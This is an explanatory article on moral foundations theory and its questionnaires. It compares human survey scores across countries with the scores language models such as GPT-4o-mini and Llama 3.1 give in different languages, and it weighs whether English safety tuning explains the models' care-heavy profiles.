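# How language models' moral foundations scores vary across languages and cultures

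## Moral foundations, the questionnaires and the claim about English safety tuning

Social and cultural psychologists developed moral foundations theory to explain why moral judgments are alike across cultures in some ways and very different in others. Its proponents hold that people everywhere start from a small set of moral intuitions, called foundations, and that each culture builds its own virtues and rules on them. The original version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Psychologists use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure how much weight a person gives each one.

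Researchers have recently also given the questionnaire to large language models in several languages. They want to know whether a model answers in Arabic or Japanese roughly as speakers of that language do, or much as it does in English. One suspicion is that training models to be harmless, which is done mostly in English, leads them to stress care and fairness and play down loyalty, authority and purity in every language.

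### The theory

The theory grew out of a dispute over how many basic concerns morality has. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought there was one, justice, and regarded respect for authority and group loyalty as a stage that children ideally outgrow. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) write in *Moral Foundations Theory* that anthropological work made this view look too narrow. Based on research in Bhubaneswar, India, Richard Shweder proposed that people around the world moralize in terms of harm and rights, duty and loyalty, or purity and sin, and that secular Western societies have mostly developed the first of these. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) repeat one of his examples in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, while Western cultures consider both acts acceptable.

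In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary theorists could already explain. They compared these concerns to taste receptors, since every human tongue has the same five but cuisines vary enormously. Graham and colleagues also compare the moral mind to a book that evolution drafts and growing up in a particular culture revises. Under this theory, we should therefore expect moral profiles to differ between cultures. The theory is purely descriptive, so it does not rank a high care score above a high purity score, and its proponents do not insist that there are exactly five foundations.

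The 2023 revision has six foundations because Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. For each foundation, the table gives a paraphrase of their definition and one item from their questionnaire.

| Foundation | What the intuitions are about | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." |
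| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute." |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and defense of tradition | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
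| Purity | Avoiding contamination of body or spirit | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Psychologists sort the original five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. In the United States, this division is also political. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. A model that scores higher on care and fairness than on the other three therefore has a profile similar to that of American liberals.

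### The two questionnaires and their scores

*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) introduced the original questionnaire, now known as the MFQ-1. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two parts. In the first part, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One such consideration is whether someone was cruel. In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", also from 0 to 5. Two additional, unscored items catch people who are not paying attention. In one of these, people rate how morally relevant it is whether someone was good at math.

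On the self-scoring form of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), people add up their six answers for each foundation, which gives a score from 0 to 30. Researchers often average the answers instead, and some number them from 1 to 6 rather than 0 to 5. The same answers can therefore produce different scores, so anyone comparing two studies has to check how each was scored.

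The MFQ-2, the 2023 revision, has 36 items, again six per foundation. Each item is a statement that people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings. Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance format because it made the scales less consistent and confused some researchers. They also wanted an instrument that works outside the West, because in several countries the MFQ-1's items had not grouped together as the theory requires. They developed the new items on data from 25 populations.

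The MFQ-1's other problem was how it measured fairness. One of its fairness items is the statement that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who cares a great deal about just rewards might still reject that statement and so get a lower fairness score. The MFQ-2 separates concern for just rewards from concern for equality, since a person can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality.

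Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality complicates the grouping of foundations into individualizing and binding. Atari and colleagues analyzed which foundation scores rise and fall together. In their American sample of 515 people, equality went with care, while proportionality went with the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. In most of the 19 other countries they examined this way, the foundations did not fall into two groups. "Individualizing" and "binding" are still reasonable names for sets of scores, but they do not describe how morality is organized everywhere. On the MFQ-2, the closest equivalent to a care-and-fairness profile is high care and high equality. High care with high proportionality and low equality would be a different profile.

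A simple figure helps in comparing profiles. The care-binding gap is the care score minus the mean of the three binding scores:

gap = care − (loyalty + authority + purity) / 3

This gap is not part of either questionnaire's official scoring, but anyone can compute it from published averages. It leaves out fairness because the two versions measure fairness differently. The self-scoring form lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. The last three average 15.0, so the gap is 5.2 points out of 30, or about 0.9 on the 0-to-5 answer scale. A positive gap is therefore ordinary, and finding one in a language model shows little unless we know the gap among comparable people. Gaps from the two questionnaires are also not directly comparable, because MFQ-1 answers span five points and MFQ-2 answers span four.

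One advantage of the gap over the raw scores is that subtraction cancels a tendency that raises all answers equally. On both questionnaires, agreement always raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with everything scores high on every foundation. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) needed a general factor, which they link to acquiescence, to model MFQ answers well. Subtraction does not help when care is already at the top of the scale and cannot rise with the other scores.

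### Languages, countries and WEIRD societies

WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies supply most of psychology's research participants. Trager and Atari (2025) note in *The immorality of too much money* that moral values outside these societies usually include hierarchy and purity as well as justice and harm, so authority and purity are among the scores to compare when a model switches languages.

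Atari and colleagues treat WEIRDness as a matter of degree, using an index of cultural distance from the United States that runs from 0 (an identical population) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). New Zealand scores 0.05, Japan 0.12 and Egypt 0.23. Sorting countries into WEIRD and non-WEIRD loses these differences, and sorting languages that way is even cruder. In their survey, people in Ireland, New Zealand, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all answered in English, and one Spanish-speaking group included people from Mexico to Argentina.

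The same point separates two ways of questioning a model. A researcher can change the prompt language, giving the model the same 36 items in Arabic instead of English and changing nothing else. This shows which answers the model gives by default to someone who writes in Arabic. In country prompting, the researcher names a country and asks the model to answer as, for example, an average Egyptian would, perhaps still in English. This shows what the model can reproduce about Egyptians when told to. A model might give English-style answers to every Arabic question and still describe Egyptian opinion accurately on request. Its knowledge of local norms would then have survived training, but an ordinary user writing in Arabic would see little of it.

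### The claim and what it predicts

Two stages of a chatbot's training matter here. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and picks up patterns in it, including the values people express. In safety tuning, developers train it further on feedback from people or another AI model to make its answers harmless and acceptable. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, asks whether multilingual models impose English moral norms on other languages, and notes that their training text is often mostly English. The claim about safety tuning is narrower because it attributes any such effect to the later stage. It also depends on the feedback in that stage being mostly English.

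The suspicion seems plausible because raters who reward harmless and unbiased answers are rewarding something close to care and equality, while nothing in that standard favors patriotism, obedience or chastity. But the claim combines three statements that need different evidence.

First, tuned models show a care-and-fairness profile in English. In a table of scores with one row per language, the English row should then have high care, high equality and a wide gap between care and the binding foundations. That gap should be wider than the one among English-speaking people, since even moderate Americans have one.

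Second, tuned models show this profile in other languages too. If so, the other rows should resemble the English one and differ from each other less than the populations who speak those languages do. Care scoring highest in every row is not enough to show this, since people in every country could also score highest on care.

The third claim is that English safety tuning causes the gap. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after tuning, and the gap should be wider after. Scores from finished models alone cannot settle the question, however many languages they cover. Comparing copies of a model tuned in different languages would be a better test still. If the language of the feedback matters, a copy tuned on Arabic judgments should score differently from one tuned on English judgments.

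The idea that tuning "pulls" every language toward care and fairness is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untuned model scores care and fairness higher than the binding foundations by 0.2 in Arabic and 0.8 in English. Tuning might add 0.5 to both gaps, raising them to 0.7 and 1.3. Arabic answers would then still put relatively more weight on the binding foundations than English ones do. Or tuning might raise both gaps to 1.3, erasing the difference between the languages. Researchers who report only an average over all languages cannot tell these outcomes apart.

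### Rival explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is the pretraining mixture. If most of the text is English, a model may learn English-speaking norms before any tuning and carry them over into languages for which it has seen less text. Developers rely on this kind of transfer so that a model can use what it learned from English and other large languages in languages with less text. If this explanation is right, the model would show the pattern the claim predicts both before and after tuning, and the resemblance to English should be strongest in the languages with the least text.

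Another possibility is that models learn real local norms from local text. Arabic writing reflects what Arabic speakers value, and a model trained on it may answer accordingly. The rows of the table would then differ in the same order as the populations do. If a population puts more weight on purity than Americans do, the model should put more weight on it in that population's language than in English. This contradicts the idea that tuning makes scores alike in all languages, but it is compatible with a shift of the same size in every language.

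Finally, differences between the rows may be measurement noise. A translated item can be stronger or milder than the original. A model may favor the middle option or refuse to answer. Many MFQ-2 items describe feelings, such as being pained or upset, and a model that has learned to deny having feelings may rate them low for that reason alone. Such differences should be unrelated to local people's scores and should change when researchers reword the items or the instructions.

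Random answers can also produce what looks like a finding. A model that picks at random from 1 to 5 averages 3 on every foundation, so its gap is zero. If it answers a share *q* of the items at random and the rest as it would in English, its expected gap is (1 − *q*) times the English one. A model that understands Farsi poorly would therefore seem to give the binding foundations more relative weight in Farsi, only because it answered some items at random.

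| Explanation | Tuned model, by language | Same model before tuning | Compared with local people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English safety tuning | Wide gap everywhere, little spread | Narrower gap | Local differences mostly missing |
| English-heavy pretraining | Wide gap everywhere, little spread | Much the same as after | Local differences mostly missing |
| Local norms from local text | Gap varies by language | Gap varies in the same order | Same order as people |
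| Measurement noise | Gap varies, or shrinks toward zero | No stable pattern | No relation to people |

Researchers need the column for the untuned model to separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining. They can fill it in where developers release both versions, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. But a model fresh from pretraining is not yet good at following instructions. If it answers partly at random, the randomness will shrink its gap, and tuning will appear to have created a care-and-fairness profile that already existed.

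## How moral foundations scores differ between human populations

The survey that Atari and colleagues ran to finish the MFQ-2 provides the most useful figures on how wide the gap between care and the binding foundations is among people. People in less WEIRD countries score higher on care as well as on the binding foundations, and the differences in purity and loyalty are much larger than the difference in authority. The common summary that non-Western people stress the binding foundations is therefore only partly right.

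### The survey behind the MFQ-2

Atari and colleagues started with 116 candidate items and cut the list in stages. They tested the items first on Americans and Indians, then on people in Iran, Ecuador and China. They chose Iran because the MFQ-1 had worked especially badly there. At each stage they dropped items that nearly everyone answered the same way or that did not correlate with the other items for the same foundation.

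In May 2021, Atari and colleagues gave the remaining 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each. A commercial survey panel recruited the participants to match quotas for age, gender and political orientation. Professional translators put the items into local languages, and bilingual researchers checked the translations. The team then removed 14 items that were tied to more than one foundation, which left the final 36.

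The table gives average scores for ten of the 19 countries, on the scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the care-binding gap calculated from those averages.

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 0.91 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 | 0.75 |
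| Switzerland | 3.95 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.95 | 0.60 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 | 0.47 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 0.28 |
| Morocco | 4.21 | 3.36 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.93 | 0.20 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.24 | 3.32 | 4.18 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 | 0.16 |
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 0.12 |
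| Peru | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 | 0.11 |

In this table, a difference of less than about 0.15 between two countries' averages could plausibly be due to chance. Each average comes from 205 people, and individual scores within a country typically have a standard deviation of about 0.8.

The 19 countries do not include the United States, although critics suspect models of copying American norms in particular. But Atari and colleagues also published item averages for 491 Americans and 380 Indians from an earlier stage. Averaging the items kept in the final questionnaire, four of which were worded differently at the time, gives a care score of 4.0 and a gap of about 1.2 for the Americans, and a care score of 3.9 and a gap of about zero for the Indians. These figures are rough because both groups were volunteers from an online recruiting service rather than samples matched to the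 population. Still, the American gap is wider than that of any of the 19 countries.

### Do non-Western people stress the binding foundations?

Atari and colleagues correlated each foundation's score with cultural distance from the United States for the 14 countries where they had a measure of that distance. All six correlations were positive. Purity had the strongest at 0.43, followed by loyalty (0.25), proportionality (0.18), care (0.16), equality (0.16) and authority (0.15). The correlation for equality was not statistically significant after a correction for running six tests.

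Care therefore rises with distance from the United States about as much as authority does. Atari and colleagues describe an older comparison, using the MFQ-1, that had a similar result. Participants from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher than Westerners on loyalty and purity, but only very slightly higher on authority, care and fairness. All of them answered in English on an American academic website, so they were hardly typical of their countries. But on both questionnaires, authority is not the main difference between these populations.

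The difference is partly in absolute scores and partly in the gap. Egyptians score higher than the Irish by 0.37 on care, 0.69 on authority, 1.13 on loyalty and 1.68 on purity. Their gap is much smaller because the differences are larger on the three binding foundations than on care. The gap is positive in all 19 countries, and in 14 of them care is higher than each of the binding foundations. A model that scores highest on care in Arabic could therefore still resemble Saudi respondents, but not if its gap were 0.9.

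Japan and Peru show why we should look at both kinds of figures. Japanese participants had the lowest average on every foundation except purity. It seems more likely that they were reluctant to say that strong statements describe them well than that they care less than everyone else about suffering, merit, country and elders. Their gap of 0.38 is unremarkable and close to Russia's 0.36. Peru has the smallest gap, but its binding scores are moderate. The gap is small because Peruvians scored lower on care than people anywhere except Japan.

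Religion may explain much of the apparent difference between the West and other places. Across the 19 countries, the average purity score was 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. The averages for the other foundations imply gaps of 0.14, 0.36 and 0.75 respectively. Four of the countries are mostly Muslim, while nearly half of the participants in Japan and New Zealand had no religion. Atari and colleagues tested whether the MFQ-2 works the same way in these three groups, but the results were mixed, and they advise caution about the comparison.

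Populations that share a language can differ widely, which complicates research on prompt language. Among countries where people answered in English, the gap ranges from 0.28 in Nigeria to 0.91 in Ireland, with Kenya at 0.33 and South Africa at 0.46. Across the five Latin American countries, it ranges from 0.11 in Peru to 0.56 in Argentina. In the three countries where people took the survey in Arabic, it varies only between 0.12 and 0.16. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate the gap an Arabic-speaking model should have if it reflects these respondents, but there is no single human figure for English or Spanish.

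### When a difference in scores is not a difference in values

All these comparisons assume that an answer of 4 means the same thing in Cairo as in Dublin. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A questionnaire has it if it measures the same thing on the same scale in different groups. To test for it, they usually model each answer like this:

answer = starting point + slope × concern

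A person's "concern" is how much they really care about something, such as purity. Nobody can observe this concern directly. The slope is how much the answer rises when concern rises by one unit. The starting point is the answer we expect from someone whose concern is at a fixed reference level.

Two countries can have different purity scores even if their people have exactly the same concern about purity. One MFQ-2 item states that the human body should be treated like a temple. Suppose the phrase sounds odd in the first country, where people typically answer 3, but is familiar from sermons in the second, where they typically answer 4.2 (these numbers are invented). Because the purity score averages six items, the second country scores 0.2 higher on purity, and its care-binding gap is about 0.07 smaller. If all six items had the same problem, purity would be 1.2 higher and the gap 0.4 smaller.

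The weakest form of invariance requires the same items to group together in every country. If the slopes are also equal, researchers can compare how foundations relate to other variables, such as religiosity. Comparing averages, as studies of language models usually do, also requires equal intercepts.

The MFQ-1 has a poor record on these tests. Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States in which it failed at all three levels. A larger test gave a 20-item short form to 8,055 people in 27 countries, and Zakharin and Bates report that the results gave little support to a structure of five foundations. In all nine countries where the researchers first tried the standard model, at least one pair of foundations had a correlation above 1, which is impossible. This usually happens when a model treats factors as separate but people's answers do not distinguish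 them.

This problem also occurs in Western samples. Zakharin and Bates collected earlier results on the comparative fit index, which measures how well a proposed structure reproduces the pattern of answers. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers generally want at least 0.95. The five-foundation model reached 0.82 in a large American online sample, 0.83 in New Zealand and 0.85 in Turkey, but only 0.68 among students in Sweden and South Korea. The questionnaire's failure to separate five foundations cleanly in Sweden is a reason not to attribute the same failure elsewhere to culture alone.

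Zakharin and Bates then built a model that did fit, and replicated it in four more datasets, including ones from the United States, Australia and China. The model kept care and fairness intact but split the three binding foundations into five. Loyalty was divided into loyalty to clan and to country, and purity was separated from sanctity. If researchers average all the loyalty items, a population devoted to family but indifferent to the nation could get the same score as one with the opposite priorities.

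However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a 2019 study of 30 societies, supports the original five foundations in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups. According to Zakharin and Bates, it used only the relevance questions, and the fit was 0.94 in both groups. Even if the same five foundations appear everywhere, this does not make the averages comparable, since the starting points (intercepts) could still differ.

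### How well the MFQ-2 does

The MFQ-2 is an improvement but still has some of these problems. When Atari and colleagues fitted a six-foundation model to data from all 19 countries at once, with each item assigned to a single foundation, the comparative fit index was 0.90. When they analyzed each country separately, it ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates. All of these values are below 0.95, although most of the other fit measures were acceptable in most countries.

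Exactly equal starting points in 19 countries would be too much to expect. Atari and colleagues therefore used a method called alignment, which looks for a solution where most items behave about the same everywhere and only a few differ substantially. By convention, researchers accept up to 25% of deviating values. The slopes were almost all equal. For the starting points, the shares that deviated were:

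| Foundation | Deviating starting points |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

Purity failed the test and loyalty barely passed, and these are also the two foundations most strongly related to cultural distance. The purity item about the body as a temple deviated more often than any other purity item, and Argentina and Chile deviated more than other countries.

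Poor invariance makes the size of the purity differences uncertain, but it probably does not explain them entirely. Egypt and Ireland, for example, are 1.68 points apart on an average of six items. Even if Egyptians answered one item two points higher for reasons unrelated to purity, that would account for only 0.33 points of the difference.

We can check how much the differences between countries depend on purity by leaving it out. Trager and Atari point out that some economists already do this when they measure "moral universalism" as the difference between care and fairness on one side and loyalty and authority on the other. If we subtract only the mean of loyalty and authority from care, the gap is 0.62 in Ireland and 0.08 in Egypt, so the difference between the two countries shrinks from 0.80 to 0.54. The difference between France and Nigeria falls from 0.19 to 0.05, which means it depends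 almost entirely on purity, the least comparable of the six scores.

Purity is also the least consistent score within countries. Psychologists often measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree with one item in a set tend to agree with the others. The usual minimum is 0.70. Trager and Atari report alphas for 20 countries:

| Foundation | Average alpha | Lowest | Highest |
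|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.86 | 0.80 (Nigeria) | 0.90 (United Arab Emirates) |
| Equality | 0.84 | 0.79 (South Africa) | 0.91 (Switzerland) |
| Loyalty | 0.83 | 0.78 (Argentina) | 0.89 (United Arab Emirates) |
| Authority | 0.80 | 0.72 (Nigeria) | 0.87 (Ireland, United Arab Emirates) |
| Proportionality | 0.76 | 0.68 (Belgium) | 0.89 (United Arab Emirates) |
| Purity | 0.72 | 0.65 (Japan, Saudi Arabia) | 0.80 (New Zealand) |

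Alpha, a measure of internal consistency, is below 0.70 for purity in seven countries: Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, France, Japan, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. For proportionality it is below 0.70 only in Belgium, but it is 0.72 or lower in six other countries, including France and the United States. These figures do not independently confirm the original study, because 19 of the 20 samples are the same people. Atari and colleagues prefer another measure, omega, because they say alpha tends to underestimate consistency. Omega for purity is higher, ranging from 0.73 in Japan to 0.87 in the United Arab Emirates.

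Purity's consistency is probably low because its items cover chastity, swearing, sexual fetishes and natural medicine, and people can feel strongly about one of these and not another. In an early sample of 100 Iranians, Atari and colleagues found a higher average than among Americans for chastity as a virtue (3.60 against 2.31), but a lower one for preferring natural medicines (2.02 against 2.46). Overall purity scores would not show that the two items differ in opposite directions.

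### Who is missing

Everyone in the 19-country survey was online and, as Atari and colleagues acknowledge, educated enough to complete the questionnaire. The survey excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks, and it did not reach traditional small-scale communities, where people live from subsistence work and deal mostly with relatives and neighbors. Age quotas do not solve this problem, because the older people who fill them are those who take online surveys. Someone in rural Morocco who cannot read or has no internet connection could not be included at any age.

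Atari and colleagues advertised the survey to Iranians on social media and could not pay participants because of economic sanctions. Asked whether respect for authority is one of the most important values to teach children, these Iranians averaged 2.13, compared with 3.13 for Americans and 3.87 for Indians. It is more plausible that the Iranians who volunteered were unusually critical of authority than that Iranians in general respect authority less than Americans do.

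Like survey panels, the text that language models learn from comes disproportionately from people who are online and able to write, so a model may match a panel partly because both leave out the same people. If those people are more religious than the panel, their purity scores are probably higher and the population's true care-binding gap is smaller than the published one. A model that appears to fit Egypt or Nigeria well would then fit the country's general population less well. The same concern applies to other human benchmarks, such as the 48-country survey that researchers have used to test GPT models, insofar as they leave out the same groups.

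## The questionnaire put to models in different languages

Several teams have given language models the questionnaire in more than one language and compared the results. The scores change with the language, but differently in different models. For example, switching from English to Arabic shrinks the care-binding gap in one widely used model and widens it in another. A model's scores can also match those of one language's speakers much more closely than those of another's.

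### Early tests on models that could not chat

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023) examines whether multilingual models pick up moral norms from English and apply them in other languages. The researchers used the MFQ-1 in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. Their main model, XLM-R, is an encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning. Encoders do not write replies, so researchers cannot ask them to rate a statement from 0 to 5. The team also tested a separate single-language encoder for each of the five languages.

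To get moral scores from embeddings, the researchers used MoralDirection, a method that earlier research had applied to English. Researchers put each verb from a set of good and bad actions into ten questions, such as "Should I steal?", and average the ten embeddings to get one point per verb. Since only the verb changes, the biggest difference between the points should be whether the action is good or bad. Principal component analysis then finds the line along which the points are most spread out. A verb's moral score is its position on that line, rescaled to run from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). Researchers can place any other sentence on the same line.

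The method worked well for short phrases after the team trained the encoders to represent whole sentences. XLM-R's scores correlated with people's ratings of the same phrases at 0.86 in English and Chinese, 0.81 in German, 0.77 in Arabic and 0.74 in Czech. However, the ratings came from an online study that collected no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The correlations therefore show that the model's scores distinguish good acts from bad ones in all five languages, but not that the model has learned local norms.

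The questionnaire itself was much harder to use with an encoder, which cannot rate how relevant a consideration is, so the team rewrote the items in the first part as simple statements. Someone who cares about the foundation would disagree with many of these statements, so the team multiplied the scores for those by −1. Encoders also often treat a sentence and its negation similarly, so the team removed "not" or "never" from two statements and "a lack of" from two others, and flipped the signs of their scores.

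Even then, some items came out negative when the team expected agreement. These items tended to contain words with strongly negative associations, and several condemned something. The scores apparently reflected the unpleasant words and not the condemnation. Hämmerl and colleagues rephrased these items too, and acknowledge that this is a kind of prompt engineering and may have changed what the statements imply. A positive score for, say, purity is therefore partly a result of the rewording. This affects comparisons between languages less, because the team made the same changes in every translation.

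Misread words are a bigger problem for those comparisons. XLM-R scored the German phrase "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65 and its English translation at −0.69, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word "gift". It also scored the German for "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90. In Czech, sentences with the word for "murderer" scored positive and sentences with the word for "generous" scored negative. If a model makes mistakes like these, a difference between its German and English scores may have nothing to do with German speakers' moral views.

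None of the encoders' questionnaire scores matched the average answers of people in the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China, either in value or in the relative importance of the foundations. The human samples were mostly university-based, highly educated and politically left-leaning, so they did not represent whole countries well. But the models' scores also varied between languages in ways that cultural differences did not explain.

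XLM-R showed weak evidence of a pull toward English. Its questionnaire scores in the five languages were somewhat more alike than those of the five single-language encoders. In the ratings of short phrases, which allow a more exact comparison, the separate German and English encoders correlated at 0.89, while German and English within XLM-R correlated at 0.95. The correlation with English rose from 0.91 to 0.94 for Chinese, stayed at 0.86 for Arabic, and fell from 0.92 to 0.90 for Czech.

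Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in XLM-R's pretraining data, did not move toward English at all. If English-heavy pretraining made languages more similar to English, the effect should have been strongest in these two, though XLM-R's poor handling of them may have added enough noise to hide it. Safety tuning cannot explain why German and Chinese became more similar to English, because these encoders had not been safety-tuned.

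### Four chat models in eight languages

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 directly to four chat models in eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Mistral NeMo from the French company Mistral. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in a journal in September 2025.

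Aksoy used the official translations of the questionnaire, so differences in wording between the models' version and people's version are less of a concern. The prompts required the models to choose one of the given answer options. This prevents refusals, but it also forces a model that would normally deny having feelings to rate statements about being upset. Aksoy ran the questionnaire 100 times for each model and language, which evens out random variation, but *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* points out that this is like asking one participant the same question many times.

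The care-binding gap can be calculated from the averages in the preprint. In English, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.90 on care and an average of 3.69 on loyalty, authority and purity, so the gap is 4.90 − 3.69 = 1.21. In Arabic, the figures are 3.92 and 3.72, so the gap is 0.20. The table shows these gaps beside those of the people in the survey behind the MFQ-2.

| Language | GPT-4o-mini's gap | Gap among people |
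|---|---|---|
| English | 1.21 | 0.28 (Nigeria) to 0.91 (Ireland); about 1.2 among American volunteers |
| Arabic | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Farsi | 0.12 | No comparable figure |
| Japanese | 1.21 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o-mini's profile varies by language. Its gap is about 1.0 smaller in Arabic than in English, while the gaps of Irish and Egyptian respondents differ by 0.80. On this measure, the model answers much like Arabic speakers when tested in Arabic and like American volunteers when tested in English. But its gap in Japanese is identical to its gap in English, and about three times as wide as that of Japanese respondents. If the model learned local norms from Arabic text, it apparently did not do the same with Japanese text, which is also plentiful online.

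### Raw scores and relative emphasis

When GPT-4o-mini answers in Arabic, the emphasis on loyalty, authority and purity persists only relative to care. The model endorses these binding foundations almost equally in both languages, but its care score is nearly a full point lower in Arabic.

| | Care | Mean of binding scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini in English | 4.90 | 3.69 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini in Arabic | 3.92 | 3.72 | 0.20 |
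| Irish respondents | 4.01 | 3.10 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian respondents | 4.38 | 4.26 | 0.12 |

Among people, by contrast, the gap between care and binding scores narrows because the binding scores rise. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini has a similar gap to Egyptians, but its care score and its average binding score are both about half a point lower than theirs. An Egyptian might therefore still find that its answers give too little weight to obedience, chastity and suffering.

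Random answers do not explain this pattern. If the model had answered enough Arabic items at random to reduce its gap from 1.21 to 0.20, its care score would have dropped to about 3.3 and its binding average to about 3.1. The actual scores are both far higher. However, the model would get almost exactly these averages if it rated most Arabic items a little below 4 regardless of their content. The small gap in Arabic could therefore reflect knowledge of local norms, but does not prove it.

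Llama 3.1 changes in the other direction, with a gap of 0.60 in English and 1.00 in Arabic. The English gap is within the range of the English-speaking countries in the survey and about half that of the American volunteers. The Arabic gap is wider than Ireland's and at least six times the gap of people who took the survey in Arabic. For Llama 3.1, the answer to the question about binding emphasis is therefore no, at least in relative terms.

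Neither explanation that makes a simple prediction about all languages fits both models. If models generally learned local norms from local text, Llama 3.1's gap should be smaller in Arabic than in English, but it is larger. If English safety tuning gave models the same wide gap everywhere, GPT-4o-mini's gap in Arabic should be much wider than 0.20. Different explanations may be right for the two models, since their developers used different training text and feedback. Averaging the models would hide this difference. The average gap would be about 0.9 in English and 0.6 in Arabic, which looks like a modest adaptation to Arabic speakers, even though only GPT-4o-mini's gap is smaller in Arabic.

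The English results are also less extreme than the suspicion about safety tuning would suggest. GPT-4o-mini's care score of 4.90 is nearly at the top of the scale and far above the average in any of the countries in the survey. But its gap is not clearly wider than that of American volunteers, because it also agrees moderately with the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity, and its scores on them are fairly high. The scale also limits the gap, since a care score of 4.90 can hardly rise even if the model favors care more strongly.

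### Equality is low

Care and fairness do not go together on the MFQ-2, although the idea that models have a care-and-fairness profile assumes that they do. In most combinations of model and language in Aksoy's study, equality has the lowest or nearly the lowest score. In English, the models score high on care and on proportionality.

A researcher using the MFQ-1 would not notice that the models score high on care but not on equality. This difference matters for the claim about safety tuning, which predicts high scores on both. If tuning produced the models' profile, it must have raised care without raising equality much.

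One possible reason is that the equality items are partly about equal incomes. Someone can strongly oppose discrimination and still disagree with these items, and a model that tries to avoid taking sides on economic policy may choose an answer near the middle of the scale. The MFQ-2 has no separate score for equal treatment regardless of race or sex, which is closer to what developers usually mean by an unbiased answer.

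Low equality scores do not distinguish models from people, either. Equality is the lowest score in six of the ten countries whose averages appear in the previous section, and the second lowest in the other four. A profile of high care, high proportionality and low equality also does not match the typical American liberal, since people in the American sample who scored high on care tended to score high on equality too.

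### An apparent error about purity, and the WEIRD grouping

Aksoy also divides the eight languages into WEIRD and non-WEIRD ones and reports that purity is consistently higher in the WEIRD languages. The preprint's own averages by language contradict this for GPT-4o-mini, whose mean purity score is about 3.21 in the WEIRD languages and about 3.47 in the others. The reported pattern would also be surprising, because among people purity is the foundation that rises most with cultural distance from the United States.

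The most likely explanation is that the two means are swapped in the preprint's table comparing the groups. The same table gives a negative t-value for purity in GPT-4o-mini. The sign of a t-value depends on which group has the higher mean, and here it fits a lower score in the WEIRD languages. If the means are switched back, GPT-4o-mini's purity score is about 0.26 higher in the non-WEIRD languages. People's scores differ in the same direction, though the model's difference is much smaller than the 1.68 between Egypt and Ireland. The abstract of the journal version says only that the results vary considerably by culture and language.

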